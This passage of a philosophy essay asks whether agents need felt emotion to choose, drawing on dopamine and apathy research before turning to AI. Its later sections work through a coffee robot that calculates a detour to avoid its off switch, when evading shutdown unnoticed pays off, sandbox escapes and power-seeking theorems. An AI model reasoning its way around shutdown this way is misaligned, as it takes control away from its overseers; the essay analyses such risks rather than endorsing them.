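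Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues (2007), in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, found that healthy people squeeze harder for larger sums of money even when they can't report how much is at stake. They may still have felt a faint excitement without knowing its cause. In an experiment that *Why Don't You Try Harder?* describes, people with depression squeezed harder when emotionally aroused, whether the emotion was positive or negative, but no harder for more money. Yet they felt that they had tried harder for the larger sums. So emotion can add force to an action without making that force more responsive to the expected reward.

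### Restoring the effect of reward

In at least one patient, drugs restored the influence of reward on behaviour. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man whose strokes had damaged the globus pallidus on both sides. He had been outgoing, but after the strokes he sat at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. He lost his job and could not bring himself to claim unemployment benefit. His intelligence was normal and he was not depressed.

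In one test, KD had to look as quickly as possible at a target that appeared on the left or the right. Only one side paid, and it paid more for faster responses. The paying side changed from time to time without warning. The table gives average reaction times in milliseconds.

| | Paying side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 206 | 219 |
| KD before treatment | 235 | 236 |
| KD an hour after levodopa | 211 | 238 |
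| KD on ropinirole | 183 | 208 |

KD took ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors, after a four-week break from levodopa. The difference between the two sides had disappeared again during the break, so practice is unlikely to explain his improvement. On ropinirole, his apathy score fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, which is within the normal range, and he found a job.

This is strong evidence for a single-patient study, although only the healthy volunteers took a placebo. Levodopa had not helped LD, perhaps because LD's striatum was badly damaged, while KD still had an intact striatum for dopamine to act on. But Adam and colleagues do not report whether rewards became more pleasant for KD, so the drugs may have restored a feeling or only the influence of rewards on what he did.

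### Liking without wanting, and wanting without liking

Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists would have expected dopamine to restore the feeling. Roy Wise had proposed that the brain translates dopamine signals into pleasure. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls that he and his colleagues believed this too, and assumed that liking a reward was the same as wanting it, until their own experiments on rats changed their minds.

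To test Wise's idea, researchers needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how keenly an animal pursued food. Berridge used the taste reactivity test, in which the experimenter puts a solution directly into a rat's mouth and records its facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. The amount a rat eats is not a suitable measure, because the rat has to approach the food first. In the taste reactivity test, as *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains, the rat doesn't have to seek the food or even choose to swallow it.

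When researchers destroyed rats' dopamine neurons with a toxin, the rats stopped seeking food but still reacted to a sweet taste as other rats do. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes a similar result in mice genetically engineered to make no dopamine. Caffeine made these mice active enough to explore a maze with food in it. When experimenters restored their dopamine with levodopa the next day, the mice turned out to have learned where the food was. The mice could therefore learn about a reward without dopamine, and they apparently liked it too, but they needed dopamine to go after it.

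Raising dopamine has the opposite effect. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews experiments in which rats with more dopamine ran more eagerly towards sweet rewards, ate more and worked harder for food, but their pleasure reactions didn't reliably increase. In *Wanting what hurts*, researchers used light to switch on certain neurons in rats' amygdalas, and the rats became attracted to something that hurt them.

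A rat's face may not show what it feels, so the human evidence matters more for the felt-valence claim. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls reports that people with blocked or reduced dopamine rate the pleasure of food, cocaine or heroin as highly as before, but say that they want less of it. Addiction may involve the reverse change. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Terry Robinson and Berridge point out that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more responsive. They argue that this increases how much people want the drug rather than how much they enjoy it. If dopamine were pleasure, people with an addiction would enjoy each dose more and could get by on less, which is not how addiction is generally understood.

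John Salamone and his colleagues studied the same problem by measuring effort. In their best-known experiments, a rat could press a lever for food it preferred or eat plainer food that was freely available. When a drug blocked its dopamine, the rat pressed the lever less and ate more of the free food. The drug had made the rat less willing to work for the food it preferred, but had not removed its appetite, since it was still eating.

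People with Parkinson's disease, whose brains are short of dopamine, show a similar effect. In *Dopamine enhances willingness to exert effort for reward in Parkinson's disease*, Chong and colleagues (2015) asked patients how much effort they would exert for a given reward. The patients chose to exert more when they had taken their dopamine medication. The medication did not change how hard they could squeeze, so easier movement doesn't explain the result.

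### Whether wanting is itself a kind of affect

These experiments make it very unlikely that the pleasure of receiving a reward is what moves an animal to seek it, because a rat can enjoy a reward without seeking it, and can seek a reward more without enjoying it more.

However, defenders of the felt-valence claim can accept all this, because the claim is about feelings at the time of choice. Someone deciding whether to make coffee is not yet enjoying the coffee. In Carruthers's theory, the imagined coffee has to seem pleasant, but the taste reactivity test measures only the reaction to a taste already in the mouth. A rat without dopamine might enjoy sugar on its tongue but not find the prospect of getting some attractive. The same reply applies to the human results, since people who rate a drug as highly as ever may have stopped looking forward to it.

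Carruthers explains pursuit without pleasure differently. He separates valence from the urge to act, so he can say that raising dopamine strengthens urges without changing valence. Berridge and Robinson's terms support him. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean the pull that a reward or its cues exert, and distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which is a desire for a stated goal. Someone trying to give up smoking can sincerely want to stop and still feel the pull of an open packet. An animal that approaches a cue because of such a pull needn't be acting for the sake of an outcome, so its behaviour may not be goal-directed.

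This is a good answer, but it limits his theory, because it concedes that a great deal of reward-seeking doesn't run on valence.

He could explain the loss of pursuit through effort. Effort counts as negative valence in his model, so a rat that found it more unpleasant could still like the better food but decide it wasn't worth the work. Salamone's results fit this explanation well, but some human results don't. Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism*, studied people in whom a home-made stimulant had damaged the globus pallidus and the substantia nigra, a source of the brain's dopamine. They had to decide whether various rewards were worth various amounts of effort. Effort put them off no more than it did other people, but the size of the reward influenced them less.

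Carruthers could reply that these patients expected less pleasure from the rewards. But a theory is difficult to test if its defenders can cite weaker urges, more unpleasant effort or less expected pleasure, depending on the result. Researchers could make it easier to test by asking people, just before they choose, how pleasant they expect each reward to be. If a dopamine-blocking drug changed people's choices without changing those expectations, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

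Rolls offers another defense of the link between affect and choice. He thinks wanting normally works by influencing how rewarding something is, and that most cases in which wanting and liking separate involve artificial interference with dopamine or an illness such as addiction. He may well be right about healthy people, which would support the claim that humans ordinarily choose through affect. It gives much less support to the claim that every agent must, since an artificial case is enough to show that pursuit can occur without a matching amount of pleasure.

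The last option is to treat wanting as itself affective. Craving a cigarette feels like something, and often feels bad. Wanting also plays part of the role that Williams gives to valenced states, because it comes in degrees, draws attention to its object and pushes the agent towards it. If that is enough for functional valence, these experiments don't count against the functional-valence claim and may even support it, since animals without wanting hardly act. But on Williams's account, a valenced state can also become a target of action. Human craving may qualify, since people do try to get rid of cravings, but it is less clear that the unfelt pull of a cue does. If we count any internal push towards a reward as affect, the functional-valence claim becomes nearly true by definition, which was also the problem with treating every scale of value as valence.

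### Starting an action and choosing when asked

The businessman with auto-activation deficit had lost the ability to start an activity by himself, but once someone else got him started, he could still play bridge at a high level, which requires choosing bids and cards for what they will achieve. These patients show that starting an activity and choosing well within it are at least partly separate abilities, so we can't conclude from auto-activation deficit that a person without drive is unable to choose.

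They partly overlap. The patients whom Chong and colleagues studied gave the reward too little weight even when prompted for every decision. *Moving, fast and slow*, a review of research on Parkinson's disease, describes an experiment by Le Heron and colleagues in which people accepted or rejected offers of money for squeezing a grip. Apathetic patients mainly rejected more of the small rewards, while medication made patients accept more of the high-effort, high-reward offers. Apathy thus affects what people choose when prompted, as well as how often they start something unprompted. Habib adds that prompting sometimes fails altogether.

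Self-started action is also difficult to measure, because an experimenter's instructions supply the impetus to act that a patient may lack. To avoid this problem, Batrancourt, Lecouturier and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, filmed 14 people with frontotemporal dementia and 14 healthy people for seven minutes in a furnished waiting room stocked with each person's preferred food, drinks and magazines. Everyone was invited to make themselves at home. The healthy people explored the room and then settled into some activity, while the patients were mostly inactive. However, dementia impairs many abilities, and the patients' difficulty in exploring was also related to disinhibition and poor planning.

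A prompt might restore affect along with action. According to Baars's summary, patients with auto-activation deficit respond to good or bad news with fitting emotions, which soon fade. Their imagination can also return when something stimulates it. *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* reports a study of 13 patients, six with a complete mental blank while awake and one with a partial blank. When researchers woke the patients from REM sleep, the stage in which most vivid dreaming happens, four described dreams, including two whose minds were blank by day. The dreams were short and contained no emotion. A request to play bridge might similarly prompt a patient to imagine what each card would do, which could in turn prompt a feeling about each card. If so, Carruthers's account of choice would apply to him too.

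Other patients seem to keep their judgement of what is good or bad after most of the feeling has gone. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a 70-year-old teacher who called her nephew's death tragic but said that it would once have devastated her and was now "really not such a big deal". Laplane thought that such patients' feelings were more intellectual than emotional. If she still made sensible choices based on such judgements, that would be good evidence for the ranking claim over the felt-valence claim. But her remarks about the death are not choices, and she may still have felt a little.

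The bridge player chooses cards in order to win, but he would not have played unless someone had asked him to, and he may not care about the game once it is over. Whether winning is his own goal or only one he has adopted from the people around him depends on what it takes to have a goal.

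## Whether an agent without affect can have goals

Researchers now also use cases of brain damage to think about machines. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the AI researcher recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage, took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever asked what this implies about the role of emotions in making people viable agents. The man sounds like EVR, but EVR showed little emotion rather than none.

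Even if Sutskever's version were accurate, it would support only a claim about humans. Pushing the conclusion from the patient to all agents requires the further premise that only affect could do what affect does in humans. Lesion studies can't provide this premise, because all their subjects have human brains.

Sutskever compares emotions to what engineers call a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece can tell that they made a mistake without finishing the game, whereas a program without a value function has to wait for the final result. Sutskever thinks a machine without a value function can do anything that a machine with one can, only more slowly. If emotions are like this, the patient lost something very useful, but other agents could replace it or do without it.

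*The Motivational Regress*, an essay on the website LessWrong, argues that a flexible reasoner can ask why it should pursue any aim, and then ask the same about each answer. Unless something stops this regress, it never acts. The essay claims that valence can stop it, because nobody can ignore valence or reason it away, but that an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes, can't. But if valence works by being impossible to ignore, it needn't be felt. A program that always takes the highest-scoring action doesn't stall either, because it has no step for questioning why the score matters. The essay also limits its conclusion to brains with our evolutionary history.

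### Vulcans and a man who turns on radios

Chalmers describes agents without affect, which he calls philosophical Vulcans after the Star Trek species. They consciously perceive, think and act, but never feel pleasure, pain or any other positive or negative state. He asks whether they would matter morally, and part of his answer is that they could have goals. A Vulcan might run experiments because she judges that advancing science is important. She would not eat good food for enjoyment or get angry when an experiment failed.

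Chalmers knows of no human Vulcans. The closest case he mentions is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who is insensitive to pain and feels little or no fear, anxiety or sadness. But she has many positive experiences. Imagining a Vulcan also doesn't show that one is possible. Someone who agrees with Kant will say that the Vulcan could judge science important and still do nothing about it. Reber's patients kept collecting a food they had rated as undesirable, which shows that a judgement of value can fail to guide action, but doesn't show that missing affect is the reason.

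Whether Vulcans have desires depends partly on what a desire is. In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies discusses Robert Stalnaker's theory that a desire is a state that tends to bring about its content. Someone wants coffee if they are disposed to do whatever would get them coffee, supposing their beliefs are true. If they believe there is coffee in the tin, they open the tin. The definition doesn't mention feeling, so it allows Vulcans to have desires. It also allows desires in zombies, which are imaginary beings that function as people do but have no consciousness at all.

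Smithies rejects this theory because of Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning radios on. Smithies argues that Radioman's state isn't a desire, because a desire always gives someone some reason to act and this state gives him none. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, argue that desires provide reasons only because they dispose people to have affective experiences. Smithies's *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* goes further and defines a desire as a disposition to feel pleasure in imagining something. If that definition is right, a Vulcan can't want to advance science.

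Chalmers thinks Radioman wants to turn on radios and has some reason to, though not an especially good one. He thinks Vulcans are in a better position because they judge their goals to be important.

This disagreement matters more for morality than for whether choice needs affect, because Smithies accepts that Radioman acts intentionally. Radioman won't press a button if he believes it will set off explosives. He could presumably also buy batteries, or avoid someone who kept turning the radios off. Smithies may be right that this isn't desire, but a machine in a similar state could still seek power for the sake of its radios.

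Luke Roelofs has proposed an intermediate view. As Smithies describes it, only consciousness can rationally motivate action, because only consciousness gives an agent justifying reasons, but Roelofs doesn't specify which kinds of conscious state can do this. If conscious judgements of value are enough, Vulcans can be rationally motivated but zombies can't. Smithies grants that zombies could still be motivated in a weaker sense, in which something causes an agent to act without justifying the action. Semler argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) that even responding to moral reasons doesn't require consciousness.

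If Vulcans are possible, the general felt-valence claim is false. The functional-valence claim may still be true, because a Vulcan might have unfelt states that function as pleasure and pain do. To test that claim, we need an agent that lacks those states too.

### Having something at stake

Some researchers doubt that a goal belongs to an agent unless the agent has something to lose. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) complain that engineers treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. Living things have to keep conditions such as body temperature within survivable limits, a process called homeostasis. In creatures with minds, feelings reflect how well this is going. Man and Damasio propose using soft materials to build machines that would have to regulate themselves in a similar way, and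 they think such machines might care about what they do.

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a simple vulnerable program to see whether vulnerability would help it adapt when the rules it had learned stopped applying. The program sorts objects that can affect how well it works, so its own functioning can depend on sorting them correctly. Such a benefit would be a good reason to build vulnerable machines, but it wouldn't show that other machines lack goals.

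Other papers treat self-maintenance as a requirement for agency. *Against Coercion* (2026) lists self-preservation first among five features that a digital system needs for genuine agency. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes an artificial agent that chooses what to do by prioritizing its needs. The paper calls this agent "genuinely agentic" because its goals come from within, unlike those of most systems sold as agentic AI.

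This requirement is hard to state so that it excludes ordinary machines but includes ordinary human goals. *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents* (2021) proposes treating every goal, including a stable body temperature, a New Year's resolution and even raising a hand, as a quantity that the brain tries to bring to a target level. If any such quantity counts as a stake, a robot fetching coffee has one too. If only survival counts, it is unclear why a person's wish to finish a crossword is their own. A defender could say that the wish belongs to a creature that also has to stay alive. This may explain why the crossword matters to the person, but it doesn't show that they couldn't pursue it without that need.

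*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a similar dispute about consciousness. Some theorists think information processing has no felt quality unless the system could cease to exist. Functionalists, who think consciousness depends on how the processing is organised, reply that self-maintenance is a feature of human consciousness and not of consciousness in general. Someone who thinks an agent without affect can have goals could similarly reply that human goals involve affect but goals in general need not.

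Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, concludes that whether goals mean anything to a system depends on how it is built rather than what it does. She compared two kinds of simulated organism that had evolved in the same environment. In one, signals passed through the network in a single direction. In the other, parts of the network influenced each other. Albantakis counts only the second kind as autonomous, but both kinds were equally fit. If she is right, a system can pursue outcomes just as successfully whether or not they mean anything to it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, calls a system an agent if it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes. This definition doesn't require the outcomes to mean anything to the system, or assume that the system feels anything about them.

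The demand for stakes would also give little reassurance about power-seeking. A machine built to Man and Damasio's design would have self-preservation as a goal from the start, so we could predict that it would try to survive without the instrumental convergence argument. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which is sympathetic to their proposal, warns that a self-preserving system can be dangerous.

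### A planner and an off switch

A very simple program can avoid its own off switch without having anything at stake. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee, and its program gives success a value of 10. The direct route takes it past someone who might switch it off, so its chance of success is 0.9. A detour avoids the switch and raises the chance to 0.99, but the program deducts 0.5 for the extra distance. The program multiplies 10 by each route's chance of success, makes the deduction, and picks the detour because its total is 9.4 and the direct route's is 9.

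| | Chance of success | Total | Total with a penalty of 1 for avoiding the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Detour | 0.99 | 9.4 | 8.4 |

Without the penalty, the robot takes the detour. No step in the calculation refers to fear or a wish to survive. Staying switched on matters only because it improves the chance of getting coffee.

The program also meets both criteria for goal-directed choice. It uses information about where each route leads, and it responds to changes in the value of the outcome. If the coffee's value drops to 4, the direct route is worth 3.6 and the detour 3.46, so the robot switches to the direct route. It does this immediately, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats first had to taste the drink.

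The number 10 lacks most of the role that Williams describes, though we could still call it functional valence. It doesn't affect the robot's attention or memory, and the robot can't try to change it. The planner is therefore a counterexample to the felt-valence and functional-valence claims if they are about all agents. It fits the ranking claim, but when outcomes are uncertain it needs to represent how much better one outcome is than another as well as their order, as Sripada argued.

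People don't choose to be thirsty, so this program isn't too simple to have goals just because a programmer chose the number 10 and the robot can't reconsider it. If real agents must also be able to learn or revise their goals, engineers could add those abilities, and anyone who thinks this would require affect has to explain why. The planner's simplicity is a more serious limitation for conclusions about language models, because showing what a program can do doesn't establish how a trained model actually works.

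### LeCun, Zador and Russell

In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, and intelligence helped our ancestors compete for status. AI systems didn't evolve this way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. They point out that orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary, and that females don't seek dominance. They suggest that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than intelligence.

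In the online debate that followed, Russell replied with his example of the robot that disables people so it can fetch coffee. The planner supports his main point. LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence alone doesn't create a drive to dominate, but a machine can have a reason to avoid being switched off without one. The orangutans are weak evidence against this, because an orangutan may have little to gain from dominating others.

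Zador also questioned whether attacking people would be the robot's best plan, since they might fight back. This is a good objection to the more dramatic versions of the story. In the planner example, suppose people sometimes chase a robot that avoids the switch, so that the detour's chance of success falls from 0.99 to 0.94. The detour is then worth only 8.9, and the robot takes the direct route. But the objection depends on people being able to stop the robot. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around the off switch, and Russell said we should want to avoid that too.

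LeCun's main reply was that designers would have to be remarkably stupid to leave out safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. The penalty in the table is a safeguard of this kind, and it works. Avoiding the switch adds 0.9 to the expected value of the trip and subtracts 0.5, a net gain of 0.4, so any penalty above 0.4 is enough. In this example, the numbers also support LeCun's claim that instrumental subgoals are weaker than built-in objectives, because avoiding the switch is worth much less to the robot than the coffee is.

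However, the same penalty can fail when the goal is more valuable. If the coffee is worth 20, the direct route is worth 18 and the detour, even with the penalty, is worth 18.3. Designers would therefore have to increase the penalty along with the value of the goal, or forbid the detour. LeCun now favours something like the second option. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he wants systems that pursue objectives within built-in guardrails, and he thinks engineers can make them about as safe as aircraft.

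An essay published by Human Progress defends a similar position. It recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and are always subject to further instructions. It also suggests setting a system's reward to zero if it resists being shut down. In the planner example, this rule makes the detour worth −0.5, however valuable the coffee is. If the robot might avoid the switch unnoticed, the detour is the better choice only when the chance of going unnoticed is above about 96%, or about 91% for an extremely valuable goal.

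The rule is therefore much better than a fixed penalty, but someone still has to define resistance. A robot can avoid being switched off without disobeying anyone by leaving before the person with the switch arrives. It has a reason to do so unless the rule counts leaving early as resistance, but a rule that covers everything that makes shutdown less likely may also forbid harmless actions, such as taking a shorter route.

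The essay also points out that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate, even though it can't win once unplugged. This is true, but a chess program evaluates only moves on the board. If it could also evaluate actions that affect the plug, it might calculate as the robot does. The example shows that a narrow system can be safe, but not that a system needs an evolved instinct before it will avoid shutdown.

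Recent statements of Russell's view don't depend on such an instinct either. Tarsney describes artificial agents roughly as systems that have goals and beliefs and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. LeCun's own account of planning is similar. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says that a system with a model of the world could take a target state and search for actions that lead to it. He expects people to remain in charge of even very capable systems, because people will decide what the systems work on.

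In the 2019 debate, LeCun also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. By October 2026, he was blaming the misbehavior of autonomous agents on leaky sandboxes, according to Constantin's *'I think he's completely deluded'* (2026). Sandboxes are closed environments in which developers run agents to limit what they can affect. Leaks may explain how the agents got out, but they don't explain why the agents took actions that led outside. Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) shows that the incidents haven't made him worry about human extinction.

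The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether engineers will get the objective right, rather than whether machines need emotions. In 2019 Russell cited Facebook, which had used clicks as an objective and later had to stop. He saw this as proof that companies put bad objectives into powerful systems, while LeCun saw it as proof that they fix them. Both interpretations are fair, but LeCun's depends on people noticing the problem while they can still change the system.

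Adding something like emotion could make an agent harder to control. LeCun expects machine emotions in his proposed design to arise from built-in costs, or from the system's predictions of how things will turn out. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that several of those costs would work against human control.

LeCun thinks machines will be easier to control than people because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. They could do this with the coffee robot by typing in a larger penalty. But language models don't have a line of code that lists their goals. Developers can train a model to leave the off switch alone in the situations they test without knowing what it would do when a more valuable goal is at stake.

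## What arguments for convergent power-seeking assume about motivation

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most goals give an agent reasons to avoid shutdown and gather power, which would make not knowing a model's goals more worrying. He predicted that capable AI systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve their own abilities and acquire resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them, not urges. He identified them by asking what would help a system achieve its goals, so his argument doesn't depend on whether the system feels anything.

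Bostrom's list of convergent means is much the same but adds better technology. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow explains in *Instrumental Convergence?* that Bostrom combines the list with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. On this view, even an AI that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to acquire as many resources as it could, including the atoms in human bodies, and to remove threats, which might include humans.

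LeCun and Zador make the common objection that machines don't share our evolutionary history. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith replies in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the argument for power-seeking relies on the usefulness of power for achieving objectives, not on an inference from what people want to what machines will want. He takes another version of the objection more seriously, which is that developers can actively train systems not to seek power, as evolution never did with humans, and that this may not be very hard.

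### From useful to pursued

Thorstad adds a third claim to the distinction between power being useful and agents pursuing it, which is that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Agents could pursue some power without going that far, just as most people pursue some money but hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

The claim that power is useful assumes nothing about motivation, because it concerns means and ends and can be true of a goal that nobody has. Gallow points out that some definitions of power make the claim trivially true. If power is the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so is any other means to those ends that requires no sacrifice.

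The claim that agents will pursue power assumes something about their motivation. Power's usefulness leads an agent to pursue it only if the agent has a goal that guides its actions and the benefits of pursuing power outweigh the drawbacks. Gallow would find a billion pounds useful but doesn't try to make it, because he values his time more. People sometimes reply that a superintelligent agent would find such drawbacks small. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which we can't infer from its intelligence if the orthogonality thesis is true.

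The claim about catastrophe depends on how strongly an agent values things. An agent that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has the wrong values but threatens nobody. Thorstad describes two ways an agent's values could be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. The agent might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. Both depend on how strongly the agent values things, so it needs something like Sripada's scale, which represents how much better one outcome is than another.

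None of these claims involves affect, but Thorstad's case for optimism has a related gap. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation and says that anyone who expects machines to lack the motivation has to argue for it. That is fair, but anyone who expects machines to have it also needs an argument, because a correct evaluation doesn't always guide action, as Reber's patients showed.

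### A count of rearranged rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle mathematically whether the worry about power-seeking comes from projecting human instincts onto machines. Their model places an agent in a world with a finite number of states, where each action takes it to another state with some fixed probability. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. When γ is near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that achieves the highest possible expected total discounted reward.

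They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, they consider many reward functions *R* and calculate *V*\*, the most that an agent starting from *s* could expect to earn under each. They then subtract the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can't affect, and take the average:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

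The factor at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can either shut down and remain in that state forever, or stay on and then settle permanently in state A, B or C. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 0.5, the average of one such number. The power of staying on is 0.75, the average of the highest of three.

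An agent won't necessarily choose the option that gives it more power, because its choice depends on its rewards. Turner and colleagues therefore take any set of rewards and count how many ways of rearranging it make each option optimal. Suppose the four final states have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the states, and a patient agent will head for whichever state has the 10. That is the shutdown state in 6 arrangements and A, B or C in the other 18, so staying on is optimal in three-quarters of the arrangements and, in this sense, for "most" reward functions.

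Their general result is that an agent maximising its average reward over unlimited time tends not to end up in any one final state when others are available. Shutdown is usually one state among many, so such agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few resemble the game's real scoring. The tendency to keep options open can also be harmless. An agent in a room with a vase will tend not to smash it straight away, because a smashed vase can't be restored.

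The result doesn't follow from the definition of power alone. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to three final states, while another leads more directly to two of them. The first route has more power (0.75 against 0.67), but the second is the better choice two times out of three, because it then reaches the best final state sooner.

The rewards in this theorem are only numbers that rank outcomes, and the proof holds whether or not the agent enjoys them. It does require the agent to give weight to future rewards. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 5 at every step, while staying on gives 0 for one step and then 6 at every step. Staying on is better only if the discount factor γ is above 5/6. If γ is 0, only the next state's reward affects the choice, and as many rearrangements of the rewards favour shutdown as favour staying on.

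The theorem also assumes that the agent always chooses optimally, in a finite world that it can fully observe. Turner and colleagues say that trained agents rarely choose optimally and that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. They concede that designers don't choose rewards at random, but they think it may be hard to choose rewards that don't lead to power-seeking.

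### Agents that choose badly, and agents that learn

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimal choice. In its simplified Pac-Man, the game ends when the player meets a ghost, eats an apple or eats a cherry. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways, and the ghost is the best ending in two of them. An agent that maximises value therefore survives in the other four.

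The next examples are agents that don't maximise anything. One chooses an ending at random and survives two times in three. Another has a dial with six settings and goes to the ghost only on setting 1, so it survives on the other five. The theorem requires an agent to be *retargetable*. Roughly, this means that for every setting that sends it to the ghost, swapping some of the inputs produces at least one other setting that sends it elsewhere, and different ghost settings produce different survival settings. An agent that goes to the ghost whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

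This makes the theorem more general but also shows how little it implies about motivation. The random chooser "tends to seek power" in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, although it doesn't rank the endings or survive in order to achieve anything. The theorem describes how often agents with different settings reach particular outcomes. The claim about pursuit, that an agent will seek power *because* it serves the agent's goals, requires something closer to the coffee robot's planner.

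Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more capable learning methods are more retargetable. DQN, an early method, never learned to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards could have sent it further. Go-Explore, a later method, could find its way around the whole level, and changing the rewards could change where it went. In 2022 they thought that training an agent was not yet dangerous because agents couldn't learn the complicated actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes, but this reason weakens as agents become more capable.

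*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers how training narrows the range of goals. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal is to get the coin and an agent whose goal is to reach the end behave identically until someone moves the coin. Krakovna and Kramar call a goal *training-compatible* if everything the agent did in training was optimal under that goal. They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on.

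Training never assigned rewards to the new states, so any ranking of them is compatible with the agent's training. In this model the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If there are *n* such states and the agent is patient enough, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, this minimum is again three-quarters.

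They assume that the agent is patient, that the world is finite, and that the new situation is so different that no familiar state can be reached from it. They want later work to relax these assumptions. They also assume that no reward is negative, because an agent that expected only bad outcomes from carrying on might otherwise prefer to shut down, and that training selects at random among the compatible goals.

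The assumption that matters most for the question of motivation is that the agent learns a goal. Krakovna and Kramar define a goal as a set of internal representations of outcomes that the agent favours or disfavours. A goal in this sense is very close to the ordering in the ranking claim, and having one needn't feel pleasant or unpleasant.

### What the counts leave out

Thorstad objects that the counts depend on how we choose to divide up the possible outcomes. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. In the small example, suppose Dreamland has nine states, while staying awake still leads to A, B or C. The highest reward is now in Dreamland in nine of the twelve arrangements, so by the same reasoning most agents will choose Dreamland.

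If the prediction is right, there is an easy way to make machines safe. But it may be wrong because a sensible agent would regard all the dreams as much alike. In that case, counting states isn't a good way to predict what agents will do, so it can't show that they will avoid shutdown.

This is a strong objection to the count, but it doesn't affect the argument about the coffee robot. None of the dreams helps a robot that wants to deliver coffee, so it avoids Dreamland for the same reason it avoids the off switch. Because this argument starts from one particular goal instead of a count, it applies only to agents whose goals are easier to achieve if they keep running. Someone still has to show that trained systems will have such goals.

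Thorstad's other main objection is that agents act on the values they have, not on rearrangements of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list of things he could do, most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but he is no more dangerous than before. Similarly, a well-trained agent's good values may not be a matter of luck.

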